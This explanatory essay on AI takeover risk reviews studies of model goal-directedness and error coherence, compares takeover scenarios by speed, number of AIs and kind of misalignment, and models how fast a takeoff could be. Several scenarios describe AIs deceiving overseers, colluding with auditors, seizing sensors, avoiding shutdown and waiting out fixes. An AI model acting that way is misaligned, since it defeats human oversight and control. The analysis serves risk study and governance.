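In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this on a very simple problem. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to walk through a grid to a marked square, one step at a time, with the whole grid in view. The model chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as moving right.

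When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time, which is a harmless example of pursuing an instrumental goal. But when the experimenters removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Unlike the key-collecting agent that Thorstad describes, GPT-OSS-20B probably learned this attraction from text about other games, and the attraction was weak enough that the model still reached its destination in nearly every run.

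Arghal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and its destination within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map. In these cases, the model may have been heading for the right place with an imprecise representation of its own position.

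The probes also detected short plans. Before the model had reasoned about the grid, a probe could predict all five of its next moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After the model had reasoned, accuracy in predicting just the next move rose from 42% to 66%, but longer plans became harder to recover, as one would expect if reasoning focuses the model on its immediate step.

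A probe can find information that the model never uses. Arghal and colleagues therefore altered the model's internal activity to see whether its moves would change, and they changed only when every layer was altered at once. The researchers have not established that the maps cause the moves. The destination also came from the prompt, so even a perfect reading would have revealed only a goal that the model had been given. Finding a hidden goal that a model had acquired in training would be much harder, because nobody would know what to look for.

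### Maximiser or hot mess?

A paperclip maximiser fails its makers in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of real models look like that or are merely inconsistent. They ran models many times on the same question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. Suppose several AIs each have an order for exactly 100 paperclips and carry it out four times:

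| AI | Paperclips made | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 105, 115, 105, 115 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 20% |
| D | 98, 106, 98, 106 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

A and B have the same error, but A always makes too many, like a mild paperclip maximiser, while B is erratic. If C is an early model and D is its successor, D has lower bias and variance but is more incoherent, because its bias shrank faster than its variance.

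Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. As models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of their error. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

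This inconsistency is real evidence against picturing current models as maximisers. But a model that doesn't know the answer to a physics question may guess differently each time, which reveals little about its goals. A paperclip maximiser might also build a factory on one run and rob a warehouse on the next, with the same goal both times. And the models in Anthropic's incidents kept working on a single assignment for many hours, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long tasks make models too erratic to be dangerous.

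The forecast about more capable models is weaker still. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed training had done little to reward the wrong thing. They worry that where training has rewarded the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. Variance is also comparatively easy to reduce. When they averaged several answers from o4-mini, its variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but its bias did not change. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make their products more consistent, and doing so would also make an AI with a slightly wrong goal pursue that goal more consistently.

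## What distinguishes one takeover scenario from another?

An AI that consistently pursued a wrong goal could gain control within days or over decades, alone or alongside thousands of other AIs. By 2021, researchers had described so many possible takeovers that even specialists had trouble seeing how they differed. Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven well-known scenarios and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart.

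Takeover scenarios differ in three ways. The first is speed. A scenario is fast if AI suddenly becomes far more capable than past progress would suggest, and slow if there is no such jump, even if progress is much quicker than today's. The second is whether one AI system takes over or many do. The third is the kind of misalignment, which covers what wrong goals the AIs have and whether training rewarded those goals (outer misalignment) or produced them by accident (inner misalignment).

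Clarke and Martin include agency in a longer list of variables, but it is not one of the three because they hold it high in every scenario. All seven scenarios involve AIs that have large-scale goals and can carry out long plans on their own. Clarke and Martin thought it implausible that AIs worse than humans at planning for the future would take control of it. Since agency doesn't vary, their scheme cannot show how much difference it makes, or whether people could lose control to AIs that never seek power.

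### The fast scenarios

In the *brain-in-a-box* scenario, a single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. Bostrom and Yudkowsky made this the classic picture of an AI takeover, although Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes many others. In the outer-misaligned version, developers train the AI on an objective such as maximising production, and exactly that objective becomes its goal. In the inner-misaligned version, it acquires some arbitrary goal during training, such as making Yudkowsky's squiggles.

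Clarke and Martin doubt that the difference would matter much once the AI was superintelligent, since it would seek power and be able to seize it in either case. They say it might matter early on, because people would find a goal like maximising production easier to understand, and so might be able to bargain with the AI or threaten something it wanted.

*Flash Economy*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, has many superintelligent AIs instead of one. After a breakthrough, several systems become superintelligent over a few months, which is slow enough for developers to share the technology. Each AI runs a large part of an industry, such as construction or electricity, and tries to maximise production and trade. To avoid fighting, groups of AIs divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors.

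For the first year, life seems wonderful. Many people get free housing and food, and the AIs influence the news to keep everyone pleased. By the second year, people depend on the machine economy, any country that tries to slow down falls behind, and the AIs have made their factories too secure to attack. Industry then gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

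### The slow scenarios

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the researcher Paul Christiano describes two scenarios, which he calls "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang". He offers them in place of the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

In part 1, the whimper, companies and governments give more and more work to AIs trained on goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a police robot that lowers the crime rate by making crimes harder to report, then deceives anyone who might close the loophole. The post compares humanity to a king whose courtiers tell him all is well while his kingdom falls apart. In this scenario, nobody seizes power, and people lose control gradually. They may survive, but with little say over the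 future.

Part 2, the bang, involves inner misalignment. Many AIs learn goals that nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown, and they behave well because bad behaviour would get them shut down. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures put other systems in situations they never met in training, and those systems fail too. Afterwards, people are left with powerful AIs that they can no longer get rid of.

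Christiano wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story* two years later. It begins like part 1, but the AIs' objective is to make the world look good to human judges. For instance, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. People respond sensibly by installing more sensors and penalising collusion, which works for a while. Eventually the AIs find it much easier to control what the sensors show than to improve the world, and they kill or disempower everyone to keep the readings good for ever. Christiano says that alignment is harder and society more competent in this story than he expects, and that things still turn out worse than he expects.

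In *Production Web*, also by Critch, companies build AIs that each fill a market niche, and the AIs link up into a network that maximises output. Unlike the AIs in Christiano's story, they do not try to win human approval. People can see for years that they are losing control, but the companies and their shareholders are doing too well to stop. The story ends the same way as *Flash Economy*, but takes longer to get there.

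Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, contributed the remaining scenario, *soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage*. AIs spread through the economy without any sudden jump, and at first each has reason to obey the rules. Then one of them buys more computing hardware than its rivals and puts more effort into improving itself. Its research improves, which extends its lead until it can defeat everyone else. The outcome is much like that of the brain-in-a-box scenario, except that the world already contains many capable AIs.

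Part 1, the sensor story and Production Web all involve outer misalignment, but to different degrees. Clarke and Martin compare a training objective to a window, made up of human feedback and statistics such as unemployment, through which the AI sees the world. The AI tries to make the view look good. If the window is large and clear, it is hard to do serious damage without spoiling the view, so people fare better. A paperclip maximiser's window shows only paperclips. Clarke and Martin put the chance that the AIs leave some humans alone in part 1 at roughly 50:50, but they think extinction is the only likely result in Production Web, where the window shows little besides output.

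A smaller window also makes *warning shots* more likely. These are small or medium-sized accidents, such as the fraudulent factory report, that show AI systems to be dangerous before a catastrophe. Training does not discourage accidents outside the window, so more of them happen and people have more chances to notice the danger. It then becomes harder to explain why they would carry on.

The table places the seven scenarios beside the paperclip maximiser, in the version where it manages a factory.

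| Scenario | Speed | AIs in control | Misalignment | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Fast | One | Outer | When it becomes superintelligent |
| Brain-in-a-box | Fast | One | Outer or inner, depending on the version | When it becomes superintelligent |
| Flash Economy | Fast | Many | Outer | Around the second year, when people depend on the AIs and cannot attack their factories |
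| What Failure Looks Like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer, fairly mild | No definite point |
| Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story | Slow | Many | Outer, worse | When the AIs can take control of the sensors and keep it |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer, severe | When people can no longer stop the AIs using up vital resources |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner | During a crisis that leaves society vulnerable |
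| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner | When one AI can defeat all opposition |

The factory manager is an example of the outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box, and Yudkowsky's squiggle maximiser is an example of the inner-misaligned one. But an AI does not belong in the top rows just because its goal is to make paperclips. A company in Production Web might well make paperclips, and its AI would help ruin the world without being superintelligent on its own or defeating the others.

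### What each scenario needs in order to happen

In a follow-up, Martin and Clarke asked what would have to be true for each scenario to happen. They compared the scenarios on four characteristics: the crucial decisions people make, the competitive pressure on them to use AI, the capabilities the AIs need for a takeover, and how far short-term fixes can correct misaligned behaviour.

The fast and slow scenarios depend on very different assumptions. The AI in the box starts with almost nothing and has to defeat the whole world, so it must be extraordinarily capable. It needs very little help from human folly, because people only have to build it and then either release it or fail to contain it. In the slow scenarios, people have already given the AIs factories, money and perhaps drones, so the AIs can succeed with much less ability. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, they don't need to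 be able to seize power at all. But a slow scenario lasts for years, often with accidents along the way, so it needs an explanation of why people keep deploying systems they have good reason to fear.

The brain-in-a-box scenario is therefore open to the objection that no AI could gain so much ability so quickly. That objection is weak against Production Web, where a stronger one is that people would not be so reckless for so long.

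**How capable would the AI have to be?** Martin and Clarke compare two ways of estimating this. An economist might say that anyone trying to conquer the world will face opposition from everyone else, and so needs a large share of the world's wealth, weapons or computing power before starting. History suggests that a much smaller share can be enough. In 1920 Hitler had a tiny share of the world's resources, and twenty years later he controlled a significant part of them.

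Hitler's rise is a weaker comparison for an AI takeover than it looks, because millions of people chose to follow him and a great many others with similar ambitions failed. It does show that a would-be conqueror can gain resources by persuading the people who already have them. An AI that was good at persuasion or hacking might do the same, and Martin and Clarke think an AI that started with nothing would need those skills most. An AI that already ran much of the economy might rely on robots and drones instead.

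People would have several reasons to carry on using AI. It makes money in the short term, and a country might fear that a rival will gain a military advantage. The people who profit from a misaligned AI can use some of the profit to weaken regulation. It may also be hard to tell that something is wrong, because incomes are rising or because the AIs' misbehaviour takes years to show.

Ngo has argued against such pessimism. He argues that people usually stop uses of a technology that are bad for humanity, and he expects a threat of unprecedented harm to bring unprecedented support for preventing it. Nuclear weapons fit this view fairly well. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union used them in war after 1945, even when doing so might have brought a temporary advantage.

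Carlsmith finds the comparison with climate change sobering. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the highest levels of government began paying attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Emissions remained a problem decades later, partly because emitters do not suffer most of the harm.

Whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or carbon emissions depends on the scenario. An AI that tried to seize a power grid would do obvious and immediate harm, possibly to its own operators, and people would probably respond as they did to nuclear weapons. The damage in Production Web builds up slowly and falls on everyone, much like the damage from carbon emissions. Part 2 of *What failure looks like* is harder to explain, because its early accidents may well be violent attempts to gain power, and the pressure to keep using AI would have to be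 strong enough to overcome the alarm they cause.

Some evidence of such pressure comes from employees of the leading AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI development could accelerate until nobody can understand or control the results, and that competition strongly discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The warning about competition supports the main social assumption of the slow scenarios, although the rapid acceleration the signatories fear is more like the fast ones. Their request for a way to slow down together also suggests that people may not press ahead despite the danger.

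The number of bad decisions a scenario requires also affects how likely it is. If a scenario requires five mistakes, each with a 50% chance of happening, and the mistakes are independent, all five will happen only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But in the slow scenarios the mistakes would not be independent. A company that automates its factories because its rivals have done so will be tempted to ignore a warning sign for the same reason, so the chance of all five could be much closer to 50%.

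### When fixes make things worse

Martin and Clarke argue that people are in the most danger when a misbehaving AI is moderately hard to correct, rather than when it is hardest to correct.

If short-term fixes always work, people can correct their AIs one fault at a time and no catastrophe follows. If fixes never work, accidents pile up early, while AIs are still fairly weak, and people may stop developing them until they have a better method. In between, as in the story about sensors, fixes work on weak AIs and fail on strong ones. Each success makes people more confident, so they hand over more decisions, and they don't learn that the method has failed until the AIs are powerful enough for the failure to be disastrous.

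A slow takeover can happen only if fixes work well enough to keep people from giving up on AI but still leave it unsafe. In a fast takeover, nobody has time to apply fixes, so it hardly matters whether they would work.

Martin and Clarke thought in 2021 that AI was on course for the dangerous middle, where fixes work at first and fail later. The most workable method they knew of was to train AIs to make the world look good to human judges, which is likely to succeed until an AI can fool the judges. Developers today rely on correcting faults that they find. Anthropic, for example, removes training tasks that reward cheating. It is good news that such fixes work on current models, but they would also work now if they were going to fail later.

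Waiting for warning shots is also risky because an AI that is biding its time will not provide any. Fixes might even encourage AIs to wait, by teaching them to avoid only the misbehaviour that people can detect.

Accidents do not necessarily make people more careful. Martin and Clarke created several new scenarios by changing the four characteristics, and in one of them, *Compounding Disasters*, accidents damage society so badly that it becomes easier to overthrow. An AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, or autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can stop them. People lose trust in their institutions, and the AIs that finally take over need less ability than in most of the other scenarios. Fixes might have worked in this world, but society was too badly damaged to try them.

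In *Automated War*, AIs faithfully pursue their operators' goals. Countries put them in charge of drones and weapons factories, but they are bad at predicting one another and at judging their own chances of winning. They commit in advance to wars that destroy everyone's prospects, and their operators cannot simply order them to stand down. Testing each AI by itself would probably miss the fault, because it appears only when several of them compete.

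In another new scenario, a fairly narrow AI takes over with a single good trick, such as exceptional skill at manipulation or hacking. The Alignment Forum's alternative version of the paperclip story works much the same way. This kind of takeover requires less of the AI, but it depends on human society having some weakness that one trick can exploit.

### Which safeguards would help?

In the scenario of an inner-misaligned AI in a box, almost every useful precaution has to be taken before the AI becomes superintelligent. Its developers could check which goals it has actually learned, keep it isolated, protect it from thieves who might release it, or decide not to build it. A law that required companies to report accidents within a few days would achieve little, since there might be no accident before the takeover and no authority able to act after it. But perhaps only a few organisations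 could build such an AI, in which case a government would know which ones to watch.

Production Web calls for nearly the opposite approach. Keeping one AI in isolation would make no difference, because the danger lies in thousands of them working together. A test before release might find nothing wrong with an AI that does its own narrow job well. If one cautious company shut its systems down, competitors would take its customers. Rules that bind every competitor could help, such as limits on the water and farmland that automated industries may use, together with international agreements to keep countries from undercutting one another. Accident reports would be valuable because there would be years to act on them. The rules would have to come before people grew dependent on the machines and before the companies became rich enough to block them.

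Researchers who classify *loss of control*, a wider term than takeover, have paid more attention to what people could still do afterwards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides cases by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Where control could be regained, it recommends plans to contain the AI, neutralise the threat and recover. It also separates accidents from cases where an AI is working against people, because they need different methods of containment.

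No emergency plan can help in the impossible cases. But *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that society could prepare so well that no AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would turn an impossible case into an extremely costly one. For the AI in a box, such preparation would be another precaution, and one that does not depend on the AI's developers. For instance, better-defended computer networks would make it harder for an AI to gain resources by hacking.

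*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes two more schemes. One separates *active* loss of control, in which an AI evades or opposes human oversight, from *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the AI or feel they have to compete. The AI in a box is an active case, and part 1 of *What failure looks like* is a passive one. The story about sensors moves from passive to active, so early safeguards would need to limit what people hand over and later ones to withstand an attack.

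The other scheme grades incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A *deviation* scores low on both, *bounded* loss of control is severe but can be interrupted, and *strict* loss of control is severe and persistent. All seven takeover scenarios end in strict loss of control, so the grades don't distinguish between them. They are more useful for describing warning shots, which are deviations or bounded cases. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) lists other approaches, including one that treats loss of control as a harm even before anyone is hurt or loses money.

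### Which scenario do researchers consider most likely?

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They then estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

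| Scenario | Average probability, given an AI-caused existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence (a version of brain-in-a-box) | 16% |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 2 | 16% |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 1 | 18% |
| War made possible by AI, or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

These figures do not measure how likely a catastrophe is. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that the researchers' median estimate of that likelihood was about 10%, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the superintelligence scenario accounts for 16% of that, the overall chance of that scenario is 1.6%.

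The researchers disagreed widely, even though the averages were similar. For each scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while nearly two-thirds of the researchers gave three or more scenarios 10% or less each. Half of the answers for superintelligence fell between 5% and 20%. The researchers also had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about the odds for a fair die).

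Of the specialists, 69% gave the classic superintelligence scenario a lower probability than they had in their first year in the field. This may be only because they had since heard of other ways things could go wrong first. Even so, by 2020 the specialists did not see a fast takeover by a single AI as the obvious way for AI to end in disaster.

The survey was limited to people who had chosen to work on AI risk, and who probably take it more seriously than other AI researchers do. Their answers also reflected their specialities, with people in policy more concerned about war and misuse, and technical researchers more concerned about misaligned AI. The survey came before both of Critch's scenarios and Christiano's story about sensors, so it did not cover them, and it was answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

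No later survey seems to have repeated the question. The closest recent one is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can reconsider after seeing the others' answers. It asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. Experts still disagree about what to fear, but because the study covered only five years, it is little guide to how they would compare Production Web with an AI in a box.

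Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One replied that people expect it to come from rogue AI and overlook structural harms that accumulate slowly. Another was more worried about unethical corporations than about an evil AI, and a third denied that current methods would lead to general AI.

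### The sceptics

Some critics reject every scenario of this kind. In *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in September 2026, the cybersecurity researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says the arguments "just don't really hold water". He considers them science fiction that appeals to a childish style of thinking and helps AI companies recruit. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, regards the destruction of humanity by AI as a story that the industry has imposed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that this story draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich.

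The companies may well benefit from such stories, which is a good reason to be careful with the ones their executives tell. But the companies did not invent them. Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A scenario can also be plausible even if it is useful to a company. Lennard's complaint is about priorities, so someone could accept it and still think a takeover is possible. The complaint is also weaker against the slow scenarios, in which catastrophe develops from things that already trouble Lennard, such as powerful companies profiting from AI while other people are harmed.

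The sceptics have a stronger case when they complain that the scenarios are vague. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly, admitted in the same month that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity. Several of the seven scenarios include little detail about how the final takeover would work. To fill this gap, Martin and Clarke list capabilities an AI might use, including nanotechnology, drones, biotechnology, persuasion and hacking, but they don't explain how it would use them to win.

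## How fast could a takeover happen?

Some of this vagueness comes from the word "fast", which can describe how quickly AI becomes more capable, how quickly people put it to use, or how quickly they lose control of it. *Takeoff* refers only to the growth in capability.

AI improvement, adoption and takeover can happen at very different speeds. A company might train a superintelligent AI within weeks, while hospitals and factories took ten years to adopt it. AI might also improve steadily for decades and then seize control in an afternoon. In the soft takeoff scenario, for example, one AI pulls ahead of its rivals gradually, but its final attack could be sudden. Yudkowsky has said he mainly expects the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone drops dead within seconds and the world turns into paperclips. In that case, the takeoff would not show up in economic statistics.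 An AI could also become superintelligent very fast but gain control slowly, as people handed over one decision after another.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report attributes the later date to the extra time that deployment takes. The 69-year gap is a poor measure of that delay, because rewording the question can move such answers by ten to fifteen years.

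### How slow is a slow takeoff?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6*, give his formula for the speed:

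rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the effort each further gain requires. While people do all the research, optimisation power grows only as fast as they can hire colleagues and buy computers. Once the AI does the research, optimisation power grows with the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance falls, the doublings get shorter. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the growth in optimisation power, and the AI gains the same amount each year.

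Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can check the formula directly against data. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposes a test based on world economic output, which people already measure. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

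Christiano expected a slow takeoff because making a slightly worse version of something is easier than making the thing itself. Before anyone builds an AI that can double output in a year, someone should have built one that can raise annual growth to, say, 50%, and he thought this would probably happen years earlier. The name "slow" is misleading, because the world economy has never doubled in four years, and Bostrom would call a four-year takeoff moderate.

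The test can also give the wrong answer. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually yet have little effect on total output until shortly before it dominates the economy. Suppose AI accounts for 2% of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output then rises by 21% in the first year and 151% in the second. The AI sector has grown at the same rate throughout, but the takeoff counts as fast because output more than doubles in the second year after growing by only about 35% over the previous four years.

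Daniel Kokotajlo has objected to using economic growth to measure takeoff at all. He argues that AI could bring the world to a point of no return well before or well after growth accelerates, and that before is more likely. An AI might take control of weapons or manipulate a government without raising economic output. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson instead measured takeoff by how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

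### A simple model of AI improving AI

Let A be the quality of AI software and C the total amount of research done so far, and suppose that

A = C^r

The exponent r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and works at rate A, so that software twice as good does twice as much research in a month.

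To double A, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but the AI works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If A is the optimisation power, Bostrom's recalcitrance changes by the same factor with each doubling. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement |
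|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 | about 510 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | about 3 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | about 20 months |

With r = 2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 20.5 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so r would have to fall at some point. The model can therefore show whether progress would speed up or fade, but not how far it would go.

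The model also assumes that AI does all the research from the start and never has to wait for an experiment or a training run to finish. It uses a single number for every kind of ability, so enough mediocre AIs can replace a brilliant one. It leaves out computer hardware, although better AI might also design better chips. It also leaves out deployment and control, so even r = 2 would not imply a takeover within 20 months.

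### Is r greater than 1?

The value of r is probably above 1, but the estimates are rough. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, based on historical data. The paper's twenty or so contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed in this range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. At that speed, a year of progress at today's rate would take five weeks.

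Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring research ability with one number, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improved, a huge automated workforce would be left waiting for people to finish the remaining tasks, while improving capability alone would spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. Research has returns in both capability and efficiency, and the lower of the two has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

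Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. The share was zero in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

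On these figures, r is therefore roughly as likely to be above 1 as below it, but the speed of progress also depends on how far above 1 it is. In the simple model, ten doublings take about 49 months if r is 1.07 and 60 months if r is exactly 1. If r were only just above 1, an explosion would look much like steady progress for years.

### Can AI do the research?

Today's AI does only part of AI research and development, but that part is growing quickly. Chan and colleagues report figures from Anthropic showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even if AI wrote all the code, it could still need people to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers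 call *research taste*.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill separately from programming. AI models received eight open-ended research problems, in areas such as choosing training data for a language model. The model described an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent carried it out and reported the result, and the model decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two on each problem, worked with the same agent under the same limits. The best human attempt on each problem set the standard.

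A model's *compute multiplier* is the chip time a human expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needs. If the expert uses 40 hours of chip time and the model uses 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as a human's. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

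Final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the experts, and ignoring how much chip time the models used, they have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. New models reach good results much sooner, but the results aren't improving any faster than before. The multiplier matters for forecasting a takeoff because it works like extra computing power for experiments. The final scores are a better guide to whether AI will find improvements that people would have missed.

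The problems also suited AI, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose ones with quick feedback and answers that were easy to check. The models didn't have to choose which problem to work on, or use a small experiment to predict the results of a training run lasting months. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight problems, so its result comes from the other seven.

AI did worse in a test without experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement between humans was 77%. The researchers may sometimes have been wrong, and Fable 5 is an older model than Opus 5.5. But if AI's judgement is better on questions that an experiment can quickly settle,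 AI could speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

### What could slow a takeoff down?

A million automated researchers might have too few computers to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu show that whether an explosion occurs depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can do so easily, software alone might produce an explosion. Otherwise, each advance would have to make the next one so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers would have set off an explosion.

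Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this is mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but nobody knows how far this will work. Tadepalli deliberately leaves the computing power needed for experiments out of his model, so his 49% figure does not account for this bottleneck.

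Training also takes time. The largest training runs can last three months or more, but the fourth doubling in the simple model with r = 2 takes only about two months. Developers could avoid part of this delay by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, or by finding more efficient ways to train.

The delays are longer for anything that has to happen in the physical world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tested the assumptions behind a fast takeoff in a simulation. An agent searches for improvements among many hypotheses, most of them useless, and each test takes a fixed amount of time. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of picking at random. If a fraction s of the hypotheses would work, each test succeeds with probability

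β + (1 − β)s

If one hypothesis in ten would work, a superintelligence with β = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of success and an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance, so the superintelligence makes discoveries nearly five times as fast. Its advantage grows when good hypotheses are rarer, but can never exceed a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). In the simulation, even an agent that always chose perfectly took 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in software.

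The ninefold limit on the speed-up follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. A real superintelligence might think of a less demanding test, run thousands of tests at once, or learn more from each result. Even a ninefold speed-up would compress ten years of discoveries into about 13 months. Still, the simulation gives good reason to doubt that an AI could invent advanced nanotechnology over a weekend, as some versions of the brain-in-a-box scenario require.

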